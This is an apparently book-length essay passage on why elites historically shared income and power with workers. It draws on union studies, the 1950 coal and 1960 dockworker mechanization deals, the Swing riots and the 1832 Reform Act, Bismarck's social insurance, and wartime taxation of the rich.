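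Union households had incomes roughly 11 to 22 percent (10 to 20 log points) higher than similar nonunion households. This premium barely changed over eighty years and was larger for less educated and nonwhite families. Union membership, however, shifted toward more educated people. Around 1960, each extra year of schooling made a person about five percentage points less likely to live in a union household, but by 2000 schooling made no difference. So at their peak, unions raised the incomes of people who would otherwise have earned little. Incomes also varied less among union families than among similar nonunion families.

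The researchers estimated in several ways how much this affected the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every household has the same income, to 1, when one household has all the income.

| Method | Share of the fall in the Gini, 1936–68 | Share of the rise, 1968–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing union and nonunion households | 24% | 10% |
| Comparing the whole country year by year | 35% | 21% |
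| Comparing states over time | 14–17% | 12–15% |

The household comparison assumes that unions had no effect on anyone else's pay. It therefore misses firms that raised wages to keep unions out, and any nonunion workers whose pay fell because unionized firms hired fewer people. The national comparison includes these effects, but also the effects of whatever else changed at the same time, and the researchers regard it as an upper limit.

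None of these methods can rule out that some third cause, such as a booming local factory, raised membership and reduced inequality together. Farber and colleagues therefore used an instrument, something that changed union membership for reasons unrelated to inequality. Legalization in 1935 and the War Labor Board's rules were national policies, but they affected some states much more than others. The researchers measured the effect of legalization by the number of workers in each state who joined through the new elections or large recognition strikes between 1935 and 1938, and the effect of the Board's rules by the value of each state's defense contracts from 1940 to 1945. They then checked whether inequality fell more in the states that these policies affected more.

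A rise of ten percentage points in union density cut the top tenth's share of income by about 6 points and raised the labor share by about 3. Outside the two periods, the same states showed no unusual change in union membership or inequality. The Korean War also brought a surge of defense contracts, but without rules that favored unions, and neither membership nor equality rose. Dropping Michigan, which had the largest value on both measures, made the estimates somewhat smaller but did not change the conclusion.

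The method has weaknesses. War contracts also raised demand for less skilled workers, which could have narrowed pay gaps without unions. The researchers compared 1938 with 1947 to exclude the war years, but some of the added demand may have lasted. Estimates from the 1935 shock alone are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. Farber and colleagues do not treat the result as definitive and advise extreme caution in applying it to other periods.

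By these estimates, unions account for between a seventh and a third of the mid-century fall in inequality. That is a large effect for one institution, but it leaves most of the fall to other causes, including the spread of high schools that Goldin and Katz stress. They accept, though, that inequality fell further in the 1940s than market forces can explain.

### Decline after Taft-Hartley and 1980

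Congress had already begun to limit the unions in 1947. The Taft-Hartley Act let states ban contracts that required every worker in a plant to pay union dues, outlawed many sympathy boycotts, took legal protection away from supervisors who organized, and allowed the president to seek a court order suspending a strike. Levy and Temin judge that it took back some of the unions' gains but came nowhere near dismantling them. Membership kept growing until the early 1950s, then slowly declined. It is unclear how much of the decline the act caused. Farber and colleagues tested the state bans on compulsory dues and found no reliable effect on membership.

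Where people worked also mattered. Nearly half of union members worked in manufacturing in the 1950s. Less than a tenth do now, and about half work for the government. Politics then turned against unions. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, and many private employers became more willing to replace their own strikers.

Levy and Temin's "bargaining power index" divides the median full-time worker's pay and benefits by average output per worker. The index held steady from 1950 until the late 1970s because typical pay grew as fast as productivity. It then fell from 0.60 in 1980 to 0.43 in 2005, as productivity rose 67 percent and median pay with benefits rose only 19 percent. College-educated women were the only large group whose pay kept up with productivity.

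Levy and Temin credit government policy as well as unions. After the Depression, Washington supported collective bargaining, a minimum wage that was high relative to output, and a top income tax rate that Roosevelt raised to 79 percent. They argue that these policies spread the gains until the slow growth and inflation of the 1970s turned politics against them. In their account, new technology and foreign trade then hurt ordinary pay far more than they would have under the old rules.

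Many economists attribute the change mainly to the race between education and technology. Levy and Temin accept that technology and trade matter, but think this account leaves too much out. By 2005 the pay of the median man with only a bachelor's degree had also fallen behind productivity, so a college education no longer guaranteed a share of growth. Lawyers with similar schooling also earned very different amounts. In 1967 a new lawyer at a leading Wall Street firm earned 14 percent more than the median man of about the same age with a postgraduate education, and in 2005 the gap was 120 percent. A defender of the skills account can answer that clients came to pay far more for the very best lawyers, but Levy and Temin would still ask why clients didn't do so in the 1950s. Tax may be part of the answer. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks, whom they cite, estimate that executives would have earned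 35 percent more in the 1950s and 1960s under the tax rates of 2000.

The index shows less than its name suggests, because it compares median pay with average output and so falls whenever output grows faster than median pay. A technology that made only top earners more productive would lower it even if every union survived. Farber and colleagues provide a better guide to the unions' own effect, attributing between a tenth and a fifth of the rise in inequality since 1968 to falling membership.

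### The coal miners' bargain of 1950

Most union contracts concerned the division of income, and left the choice of machinery to management. Two American unions bargained over the machinery itself.

In 1950 the United Mine Workers agreed not to resist mechanization in the soft-coal mines in exchange for a share of the proceeds (David 2024, *Mechanization Agreement*). The union's president, John L. Lewis, had concluded in the late 1940s that coal was losing its market to oil and that only mechanized mines could pay well. He accepted that this would mean fewer miners on higher wages.

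The agreement ended a strike by some 370,000 miners that had left the country with about two weeks' supply of soft coal, according to Time's *Power of Persuasion*. President Harry Truman had invoked the Taft-Hartley Act to stop the strike. The New Zealand Press Association's *Settlement of Strike* reported in March 1950 that miners would get 70 cents more a day and that employers would pay 30 cents into the union's welfare and retirement fund for each ton of coal, up from 20. The next contract raised that payment by another 10 cents a ton.

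The payment per ton was the most original part of the bargain. Payroll contributions shrink when machines replace workers, but at 40 cents a ton, 100 million tons of coal brought in $40 million no matter how few people dug it.

Coal employers agreed to higher wages partly to secure labor peace. Coal Age's *Labor Peace, Continued Mechanization and a Changing Focus on the Environment* (2012) reports that the industry had been losing customers to oil and gas because production was erratic. The large companies also agreed because they could afford the machines and had enough coal to use them fully. Smaller competitors could not pay the new wages without machines, and many closed.

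Miners who kept their jobs did well. Their daily wage rose 64 percent, from $14.75 in 1950 to $24.25 in 1958, even as production fell by a fifth, according to Dissent's *The Breakdown of Labor's Social Contract*. Consumer prices rose by about 20 percent in those years. But the number of soft-coal miners fell from roughly 416,000 to 170,000 during the 1950s. There was little other work in whole districts of Appalachia, much as there had been little for the handloom weavers in Lancashire.

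The income from a levy on coal also depends on coal sales. As the industry shrank, retired miners came to outnumber working ones, and in 2019 Congress agreed to support the miners' pension plan with public money. The Heritage Foundation's *Government Intervention in Coal Mining Seven Decades Ago* had opposed such a rescue, arguing that the original fund dated from a temporary agreement in 1946, when the government was running the mines, and created no lasting public obligation.

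### The dockworkers' bargain of 1960

Dockworkers on the Pacific coast had a different kind of leverage. Their union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, had won rules that fixed the size of work gangs, limited the weight of each load, and in some cases required dockworkers to handle cargo again after others had packed it. These rules kept people employed and would have made shipping containers almost pointless, since a container's main advantage is that nobody unpacks it at the port.

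Harry Bridges, the union's president, and other leaders had concluded that local resistance would eventually lead to a showdown with the employers, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. They decided to sell the rules to the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented the shipping and dock companies, while employers still needed the union's consent.

*The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (ILWU Local 19, 1960) gave employers the right to change working methods, use labor-saving machines and hire only the workers a job required. The basic gang for ordinary cargo became nine people on most ships, with extra workers only when cargo had to be lifted by hand. In return, employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years, on top of $1.5 million already set aside, for a total of $29 million. The contract also banned "speed-up", defined as an onerous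 workload on the individual worker, as distinct from higher output through better equipment.

The fund guaranteed workers a minimum number of paid hours a week if the new methods reduced their work, and it paid for early retirement. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a decline in trade. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day that a port stopped work in breach of the agreement, so such strikes put the workers' own benefits at risk.

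Only "present fully registered" dockworkers and clerks qualified for the fund. Casual workers, those with a lower grade of registration and anyone who might have joined the docks later got nothing, though many of the jobs that disappeared would have been theirs. This fits power resources theory, because the fully registered members dominated the union and its bargaining. Shippers and the ports also gained. Air Freight News (2023) credits the agreement with helping West Coast ports benefit from the growth of container traffic from Asia, while ports on the East and Gulf coasts, where dockworkers resisted automation, benefited less.

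In both industries employers paid because workers could still prevent them from using the new machines profitably. A machine strengthens a firm's bargaining position only if the firm can run it without the union's agreement, and in 1950 and 1960 firms usually could not. Workers lost much of that leverage once the machines were in place. The dockworkers' agreement expired in 1966, and the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) later cited it in a letter defending the right to automate a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles.

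## Third view: rulers conceded to prevent revolt

According to the third view, rulers shared income and political power because they feared violent crowds. Unlike the dockworkers of 1960, who could close a port and vote, an English farm laborer in 1830 had no union or vote, and most farmers could easily replace him. But he could still join a crowd and burn the farmer's barn. On this view, the vote later brought much of the rest of the settlement, including public schools, higher taxes and social insurance.

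### Why a passing threat can win a lasting vote

Rulers who face a revolt can repress it, pay people to stay quiet, or share power. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain why the rich might share power even though a poor majority with the vote can tax them every year. Their explanation rests on the commitment problem. If the poor are dangerous only now and then, they will not believe a promise of payments in the quiet years.

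Their model has a rich elite, which starts with all the political power, and a poor majority. Each year, everyone first learns whether a revolt is possible. The elite then either gives the poor the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, whose proceeds are shared equally and so move money from rich to poor. Finally, the poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it destroys part of the country's wealth. Once the poor have the vote, they set the tax in every later year.

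The elite can pay the poor only a limited amount in one year, because people move their work out of the taxed economy when the tax rate gets too high. In a year without a threat of revolt, the elite has no reason to pay anything. So when a revolt is possible, the poor compare one certain payment, plus whatever later threats may bring, with what they could take permanently by revolting.

The following illustration is much simpler than the model, and its numbers are invented. A revolt would give a poor family 4 a year forever. The family values income a year from now at nine-tenths of income today, so the revolt is worth 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. The most the elite can pay the family is 10 a year, and it pays only in years of threat. This year is one of them. If *p* is the chance of a threat in any later year, then:

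value of the payments = 10 + 90 × *p*

The 90 is what 10 a year would be worth today if it arrived every year from next year on.

| Chance of a threat in a later year | Value of the payments | Value of a revolt | What the poor do if the elite only pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | 40 | Revolt |
| 0.5 | 55 | 40 | Accept the payments |

The two values are equal when the chance of a threat is one in three. If threats are more common, the elite can keep power and may not need to pay the full 10. At a chance of 0.5, paying about 7.3 in each dangerous year would match the value of a revolt. If threats are rare, the elite would gladly promise 5 every year, which is worth 50. But it could stop paying in the next quiet year, so the poor would not believe the promise, just as people today might doubt a promise to share future income from AI. Giving the poor the vote solves this because they can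 then collect the tax themselves.

The model therefore predicts that well-organized workers, who are a constant threat, get payments, while workers who are only occasionally a threat get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced social insurance without giving up political control, while Britain and France extended the vote. The more unequal a country is, the more the poor would gain from a revolt, and the harder it is to buy them off one year at a time.

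Some concessions, such as land, are hard to take back. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland under its 1949 reform, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, both under pressure from the communist victory in China. Families who owned land could build wealth without further help from the government. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why neither country became democratic until decades later.

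The model makes strong assumptions. It leaves out repression, which later versions of the theory include (Cox, Fresh and Saiegh 2023, *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*). It also assumes that rulers cannot take the vote back, as they did in France. The revolution of 1848 won the vote for all men there, but new restrictions took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup in 1851.

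### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

England in the early 1830s is a test of two parts of the theory: whether new machines can drive people to riot, and whether riots make rulers give way.

Threshing (beating grain loose from its husks) was the main winter work on many English farms and supplied up to half of a laborer's winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers bought more of them after 1810, as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. Women and boys could run it, so the men who lost their winter work did not get new jobs in return.

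Riots began in Kent in August 1830, after poor harvests. Crowds of laborers burned barns and haystacks, broke machines and demanded money and food from farmers and clergymen. Many threatening letters carried the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. Researchers have counted around 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, added those listed in farming surveys of the period, and matched both to 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

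This comparison could mislead in either direction. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, or something else may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrument, much as Farber and colleagues used war contracts in their study of unions. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots in 1830–32. Before 1830 they had been about as peaceful as other parishes, which suggests that the soil itself did not affect how likely people were to riot.

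The soil method implies that each recorded machine led to about 6.4 extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is too high to take literally, because with an average of 0.062 recorded machines per parish, it implies 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that occurred. The margin of error is wide, and many machines are missing from the data. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine had advertised one. The evidence that machines caused riots is good, but the number of riots per machine is very uncertain.

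Machines were less closely linked to riots where laborers could find other work nearby. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link was only a third as strong as in the other half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which laborers used to graze their own animals. Both results are only suggestive because they come from the simple comparison, but the history of the handloom weavers is consistent with them.

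The government sent troops, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death. The courts hanged 19 of them and shipped nearly 500 rioters to Australia as convicts. Any concession would therefore have had to come through Parliament.

### Riots and the election of 1831

At most 3 percent of the English population could vote in 1830. Some villages with a few dozen voters had seats in the House of Commons, while large industrial towns such as Manchester had none. The Whigs, a party led by aristocrats, wanted limited reform, and the Tories opposed it. The Whig leader, Earl Grey, became prime minister in November 1830, at the height of the riots. He told the House of Lords that the aim of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

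His bill passed a first crucial vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. Grey then called an election, which became a referendum on reform, and the Whigs won it easily. Most of the riots took place between the previous election, in the summer of 1830, and this one. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, used this timing to ask whether voters who had seen riots nearby turned toward reform.

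Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a rise of 0.47 percentage points, after controlling for each constituency's past voting, economy and voting rules. Constituencies in the quarter with the most riots gained about 5 points more than those in the quarter with the fewest. Aidt and Franck credit the riots with about half of the national rise, though 5.2 of the 13.7 points is closer to two-fifths. Riots did not predict the 1830 results, which supports the view that the riots changed votes.

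Aidt and Franck also used walking time from Sevenoaks, the Kent town where they place the first riots, as an instrument for the riots. Riots were rarer farther from the town, and walking time should not otherwise have affected how people voted. With this method, they estimated an effect about five times as large, enough to explain the whole Whig gain.

Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, disputes the larger estimate. He argues that it comes from assuming every riot had the same effect everywhere. In the online appendix, he calculates that the riots could have moved between 23 and 30 seats from opponents of reform to supporters, or 46 if riots up to 50 km away count. Grey's government won the 42 Commons votes on reform by an average of 96.5 votes. Moving 46 seats to the other side would have cut that margin by 92, so the bill would still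 have passed.

Saiegh also finds the instrument weaker than it looks. Constituencies in the same county lay at similar distances from Sevenoaks, so the 244 constituencies provide much less than 244 independent pieces of evidence. After he adjusts for this, the simplest version of the large estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Leon-Ablan, Aidt and Satchell, 2021) finds that news of the riots traveled through personal and trade contacts, not along the transport network, and that local organizers helped the riots spread. This fits poorly with the earlier account of unorganized riots moving along the main roads.

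Saiegh's count compares places near riots with places farther away, so it misses any fear that spread across the whole country. In 1830 a revolution had just overthrown the French king, and well-informed people everywhere in England knew it. Dasgupta and Ziblatt, whose results Aidt and Franck summarize in a second paper, found that interest rates on British government bonds rose before the reform and fell back as soon as it passed, which suggests investors thought the act had removed a danger.

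In that second paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, Aidt and Franck examine the vote that the government won 302 to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings swayed members of Parliament more than violence did. Riots in towns had some influence, but rural riots had none. Some members voted for reform because their area would gain seats.

The strongest sign that unrest mattered comes from the bill's last stage, which none of these estimates measure. After the House of Lords rejected it and Grey resigned in May 1832, riots and mass protests broke out in London and the industrial towns. The king abandoned an attempt to form a Tory government and promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tory lords gave way. Middle-class reform groups supported many of these protests, so rulers in 1832 probably feared an alliance between the middle class and the workers.

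### Who gained from the 1832 act

The Reform Act gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth £10 a year and to larger tenant farmers in the countryside. It raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent. Farm laborers, who had done the rioting, did not get the vote. Two years later, the Poor Law of 1834 aimed to replace payments to laborers at home with relief in deliberately harsh workhouses. Studies that Cox and colleagues cite found no gain in welfare from the law and a rise in petty crime among people trying to avoid the workhouse.

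This is a serious problem for the commitment theory. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only some of the poor commits the rich to nothing unless the poor become the majority of voters. In 1832 they were nowhere near a majority. Aidt and Franck suggest a different motive, that a limited reform could break any bond between radical politicians and the poor. On this reading, the Whigs still acted out of fear, but they sought allies against the rioters rather than peace with them.

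Cox and colleagues go further and argue that the riots made the propertied classes want better policing. Landowners had long opposed professional police because they feared a king would use them. The Whigs put the civil budget under Parliament's control in 1831, reformed elections in 1832, and in 1835 required towns to elect councils and set up police forces. These reforms gave taxpayers control over the people who ran the police. Similarly, shareholders want votes because they won't put money into a company they cannot check.

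The evidence is suggestive. In November 1830, members of Parliament from counties with more riots were more likely to vote against the Tory government, which had been slow to act against the rioters. Towns near riots later spent about 35 percent more per person on their first police forces, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Members from riot-hit counties were no more likely than others to talk about violence or disorder in debates on reform. This is imperfect evidence of whether they feared revolt, because politicians may not want to admit that a mob has frightened them. But the police explanation accounts for who received the vote in 1832 better than the theory of a bargain with the poor does.

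Two other movements failed to win concessions at the time. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, textile workers in the Midlands and the north of England, smashed machines that they blamed for low pay and lost work. Employers kept using the machines, and the government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and a court at York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

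The Chartists had more support and clearer demands. Their People's Charter of 1838 called for a vote for every adult man, a secret ballot, equal constituencies, annual elections, pay for members of Parliament, and no property requirement for members. Millions signed their petitions, but Parliament rejected the first two in 1839 and 1842. On April 10, 1848, after revolution broke out again in France, the Chartists gathered in London to march on Parliament with a third petition. The government brought in soldiers and enrolled tens of thousands of volunteer constables, many of them from the middle class that had gained the vote in 1832. The Chartist leader, Feargus O'Connor, called off the march, and the movement faded.

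A defender of the theory can argue that neither movement could have beaten the army, so rulers had no need to give way. That may be true, but the argument is circular unless there is a way to judge how serious a threat was other than by whether rulers conceded. A defender could also count the 1846 repeal of tariffs on imported grain and the 1847 ten-hour day for women and teenagers as economic concessions to keep workers quiet. The model predicts such concessions when threats keep coming back, as the Chartist threat did. But both laws also had supporters with other motives, including, for the repeal, manufacturers who wanted free trade.

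The reform of 1867 fits this view better. In the 1850s Lord John Russell repeatedly proposed giving the vote to better-off workers, but the Commons refused because the streets were quiet and members saw no need. Then the economy slumped, a national Reform League formed and, in July 1866, riots broke out in London's Hyde Park. The 1867 act nearly doubled the electorate, from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, and made workers the majority of voters in the towns.

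Other historians attribute this act to competition between parties, because the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli pushed through a more generous bill than the one he had helped to defeat a year earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the act added far more voters in the towns, where the Conservatives were weak, than in the countryside, where they were strong, and that the party lost the next election. The loss is weak evidence, since politicians often misjudge elections, but the larger increase in town voters is harder to explain as a bid for votes. Party competition and pressure from the streets may both have mattered, if Disraeli saw reform as inevitable and chose to shape it himself.

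Redistribution followed, but more slowly than in the model, where the poor set the highest possible tax as soon as they can vote. Schools enrolled 40 percent of English ten-year-olds in 1870 and all of them by 1900. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, partly because of the First World War. Britain did not introduce National Insurance until 1911.

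Foreign revolutions provide some of the best evidence for the theory because they can frighten rulers even without a local riot. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that a revolution somewhere in Europe was associated with 75 percent higher odds of a voting reform in neighboring countries. In one clear case, Sweden's Conservatives blocked full democracy in 1917 but accepted it in 1918, after revolutions in Russia and Germany and mass protests by workers at home. Sweden redistributed almost nothing before 1920, but redistribution rose sharply afterward.

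### Bismarck's insurance laws

Germany had compulsory sickness insurance 28 years before Britain, even though Britain was richer, so rising output cannot explain the difference. On the third view, Germany's rulers had more reason to make regular payments because its workers were better organized.

The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, combined repression with concessions. In 1878 the Reichstag, the national parliament, banned socialist associations, meetings and newspapers, though socialists could still run for the Reichstag as individuals. The ban lasted until 1890, and while it was in force Bismarck introduced three insurance laws.

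| Law | Who paid | What workers got |
|---|---|---|
| Sickness, 1883 | Workers two-thirds, employers one-third | Medical care and up to 13 weeks of sick pay, usually at half the local wage |
| Accidents, 1884 | Employers | Up to two-thirds of earnings for a worker who could no longer work |
| Old age and disability, 1889 | Workers and employers equally, plus a state subsidy | A disability pension, or an old-age pension from 70 |

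The laws cost the state little, since only the third drew on public money, but they gave workers a reason to want the state to survive. The historian Williamson, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote, thinks the program mainly aimed to avoid revolution and reconcile workers to the state.

If the laws were meant to win workers away from the socialists, they failed. The socialists won 6.1 percent of the vote in 1881, 9.7 percent in 1884 and 10.1 percent in 1887. In 1890, after all three laws had passed, they won 19.7 percent, more than any other party, and by 1912 they had 34.8 percent. The insurance system also helped the socialists, because workers elected most of the people who ran the local sickness funds, and over time many socialists took jobs there.

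These figures cannot show what would have happened without the laws. Factory employment was growing quickly, so the socialist vote might otherwise have risen even faster. The ban on socialist organizations was in force during the same years and may have made workers angrier or kept the party small, so the effect of the insurance is hard to isolate. The laws look more successful if the goal was only to prevent a revolt, because Germany had no revolution until 1918. But the country also had a large and loyal army, and nothing proves that modest sick pay made the difference.

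Germany also fits the model less well than it first appears, because men over 25 could already vote in national elections before Bismarck introduced the insurance. But they did not control the government. The Reichstag could not appoint or dismiss ministers, landlords controlled much of the rural vote, and Prussia, the largest state, gave more weight in its own elections to people who paid more tax. In the model, the vote is valuable because it lets the poor set taxes, which the vote alone did not do in Germany.

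The insurance laws outlasted Bismarck, who lost office in 1890. Workers who had paid contributions expected their benefits, and later governments still faced the socialist vote that the laws were meant to weaken. The old elite gave up political control only after the army collapsed in the autumn of 1918. With units in revolt and the economy failing, it could neither repress unrest nor pay for more concessions, and it accepted a parliamentary democracy.

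## Fourth view: governments and employers needed workers' cooperation

The fourth view is that settlements happen when a government or an employer needs people's willing cooperation, for example to fight a long war or keep a factory running without strikes, and finds a deal easier than force. The stronger side gains from the bargain and sometimes proposes it. In November 1918, Germany's leading industrialists signed an agreement with the trade unions on terms they had refused only days earlier. Millions of soldiers were about to come home, and the factories could not return to peacetime work without the unions' help. The best evidence about governments comes from wartime taxes, and about employers from Scandinavia.

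### Conscription and taxes on the rich

The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 to 77 percent during the First World War, as Michigan Radio reports. Several other countries at war made similar changes. *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage 2010) argues that mass armies explain these increases better than democracy or left-wing parties do.

In their account, most debates about taxing the rich are about what it means for a state to treat people as equals. Opponents of high rates say everyone should pay the same rate. Supporters often reply that a dollar matters less to a rich person, but many voters find this unconvincing. More of them are persuaded by the "compensatory" argument that the rich should pay more because the state has already favored them in some other way. Mass conscription made this argument easy to believe because the state sent young men to die while owners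 of capital stayed home and often profited from war orders.

Canada followed this sequence closely, according to *Taxing the Rich* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2015). Its Conservative government at first fought with volunteers and paid for the war with tariffs, consumption taxes and debt, adding a tax on war profits in 1916. As late as April 1917 the finance minister rejected an income tax. In May the government announced conscription, and unions and the left demanded the "conscription of wealth" as well. In July the government introduced an income tax bill. Its supporters campaigned in the autumn election on a promise that "wealth will be conscripted".

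Scheve and Stasavage collected the top income tax rates of 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They count a war as a mass war for a country if at least 2 percent of its population served. After war broke out in 1914, top rates rose far more in the countries that mobilized than in those that did not. Over the whole period, a mass war added 15 to 17 percentage points to the top rate, depending on the method. Giving all men the vote raised the rate by less than half a point by one method and lowered it by about 2 points by another. The first estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 10 points.

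The vote may have mattered most during wars. In one version of the analysis, a mass war raised the top tax rate by about 1 percentage point in countries without competitive elections and by about 24 points in countries with them. In another version, the difference is only 6 points and could be due to chance. If the larger difference is real, conscription gave people grounds to demand higher taxes on the rich, and they could use elections to press that demand.

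Taxes rose on everyone in wartime, but much less on the poor. Scheve and Stasavage reproduce a 1943 estimate of all the taxes that people in Britain paid, as a percentage of their income:

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £1,000 | 5.2 | 16.9 | 11.8 | 32.2 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

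The 1937 column matters most for the theory of lasting settlements because the rich were still paying wartime rates nineteen years after the fighting stopped. Juliana Londoño Vélez also found that mass wars, not democracy, raised top tax rates and that the effect lasted, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015).

Governments at war might also tax the rich because they need money and the rich have most of it. Scheve and Stasavage reply that the most financially desperate countries were not the ones that taxed the rich most. But comparing whole countries cannot settle the question, because conscription and war debt came at the same time. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, therefore compares places within Britain, which shared the same national debt but lost very different numbers of men. He matched the home addresses of 839,626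 British war dead to 509 constituencies in England and Wales.

Between 1918 and 1935, each additional percentage point in the death rate among a constituency's conscripts was associated with a 0.47-point higher vote share for Labour and other left-wing parties. A death rate 3 points higher everywhere would have given the left 91 more seats over the period's seven general elections, or about 13 per election. Members of Parliament from constituencies with higher death rates were also more likely to support progressive taxes in 424 recorded votes. The link was strongest among Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed such taxes. Tchaouchev thinks the need for money probably mattered too.

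Mass war raised taxes on the rich more in some countries than in others. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin 2020) finds that it raised them only where elites lacked the economic resources to block the increases. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) finds that countries whose factories and housing were heavily damaged raised top tax rates much less than countries that fought but stayed intact. In West Germany after 1945, for example, politicians argued that the country needed rich people's savings to rebuild. The West German public may have had the same moral claim as the British public, but the state needed investors more.

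Scheve and Stasavage also tested the common idea that inequality leads voters to tax the rich, and found that it did not. High top rates predicted lower inequality in later years, but high inequality did not predict higher top rates. They attribute the tax cuts of the late twentieth century to the end of mass wars, after which the compensatory argument lost its force. The other usual explanations, concern about growth and the free movement of capital, fit less well. Politicians had warned since the nineteenth century that high taxes would hurt growth, and countries that let capital move freely did not have lower top rates of personal income tax.

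### Scheidel's harsher version

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel gives war a larger role. He argues that four things have greatly reduced inequality: mass-mobilization war, violent revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics. Peaceful reform, he argues, has rarely done much on its own. In Japan, the richest 1 percent's share of income fell from about 20 percent in 1938 to about 6 percent in 1945, as the government controlled rents, dividends and pay, and bombing and inflation destroyed much of the remaining wealth.

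Scheve and Stasavage describe a democratic bargain, in which voters ask the rich for a fair share and get it. In much of Scheidel's evidence, the rich become poorer without any bargain, because their assets are destroyed or lose their value. Japan's wartime government, for example, did not have to win a fair election. Haffert's results suggest that destruction can even work against the bargain, since it makes the rich poorer while weakening the case for taxing them.

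Scheidel's argument is hard to test because large wars, revolutions and epidemics change so much at once. Sweden is an awkward case for the argument because it became one of the most equal countries in the world without fighting in either world war. Scheidel answers that the threat of invasion led neutral Sweden to mobilize and raise taxes too. That is true, but the Social Democrats had been in government since 1932, and the main agreement between unions and employers came nine months before the Second World War began.

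### The Beveridge Report and the Belgian pact

Wartime governments also made promises about life after the war. In 1941 the British government asked the economist William Beveridge to review the country's separate insurance schemes. His report, published in December 1942, proposed that nearly everyone pay the same weekly contribution and receive the same benefits in unemployment, sickness and old age, without having to prove they were poor. It also assumed that the state would set up a national health service, pay allowances for children and prevent mass unemployment.

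Beveridge himself argued that citizens would concentrate harder on the war if they felt that the government would have plans for a better world ready in time. Hundreds of thousands of people bought his report, and nearly nine in ten people polled wanted the government to adopt it.

The government, however, did not hurry to win its soldiers' goodwill. Winston Churchill, the prime minister, did not want to make expensive promises before victory, and the War Office withdrew a summary of the plan written for troops soon after issuing it. When ministers responded coolly to the plan in Parliament in February 1943, more than a hundred members voted against the government. The Conservative member Quintin Hogg warned in that debate that people who did not get social reform would turn to revolution, which is the argument of the third view. The war created the demand for the plan and gave it moral weight,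 but most of it became law only after Labour won the election of 1945, when the war in Europe was over.

During the German occupation, Belgian union leaders, employers and civil servants met in secret, and in April 1944 they agreed on a plan for the peace. Workers would respect employers' authority in the firm, and in return employers would accept collective bargaining and compulsory social insurance. The agreement had no official status, and the government in exile had no part in it. But after the liberation in September, Achille Van Acker, the labor minister, who had helped to negotiate it, put much of it into a social security law within four months.

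The Belgian employers made concessions because they expected to need labor peace to rebuild, not because they needed soldiers. They also had reason to worry about the strength of the communists after the war. The historian Martin Conway thinks the vision of a new welfare system mattered less than the common ground that the talks revealed. That fits the fourth view well, though a secret meeting of moderates is probably weak evidence of what other employers wanted.

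### Denmark's lockout and the September Compromise

Employers could have their own reasons to want strong unions. Denmark had many small strikes in the 1890s, some by workers who were hard to do without. Arbejdermuseet's *The Great Lockout of 1899* points out that Copenhagen had no sewers when the workers who emptied its latrines walked out in 1892, so rich and poor alike depended on them. A union could strike one firm at a time while its members elsewhere kept working and funded the strike.

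Both sides then organized nationally. Employers formed an association in 1896. In January 1898, 405 delegates representing 70,000 workers founded a confederation of unions, according to Grelle's *DsF and the September Settlement*. The confederation ran a strike fund, which paid only for strikes its executive committee had approved. Union leaders, too, wanted some control over local walkouts, since every strike drew on the shared fund.

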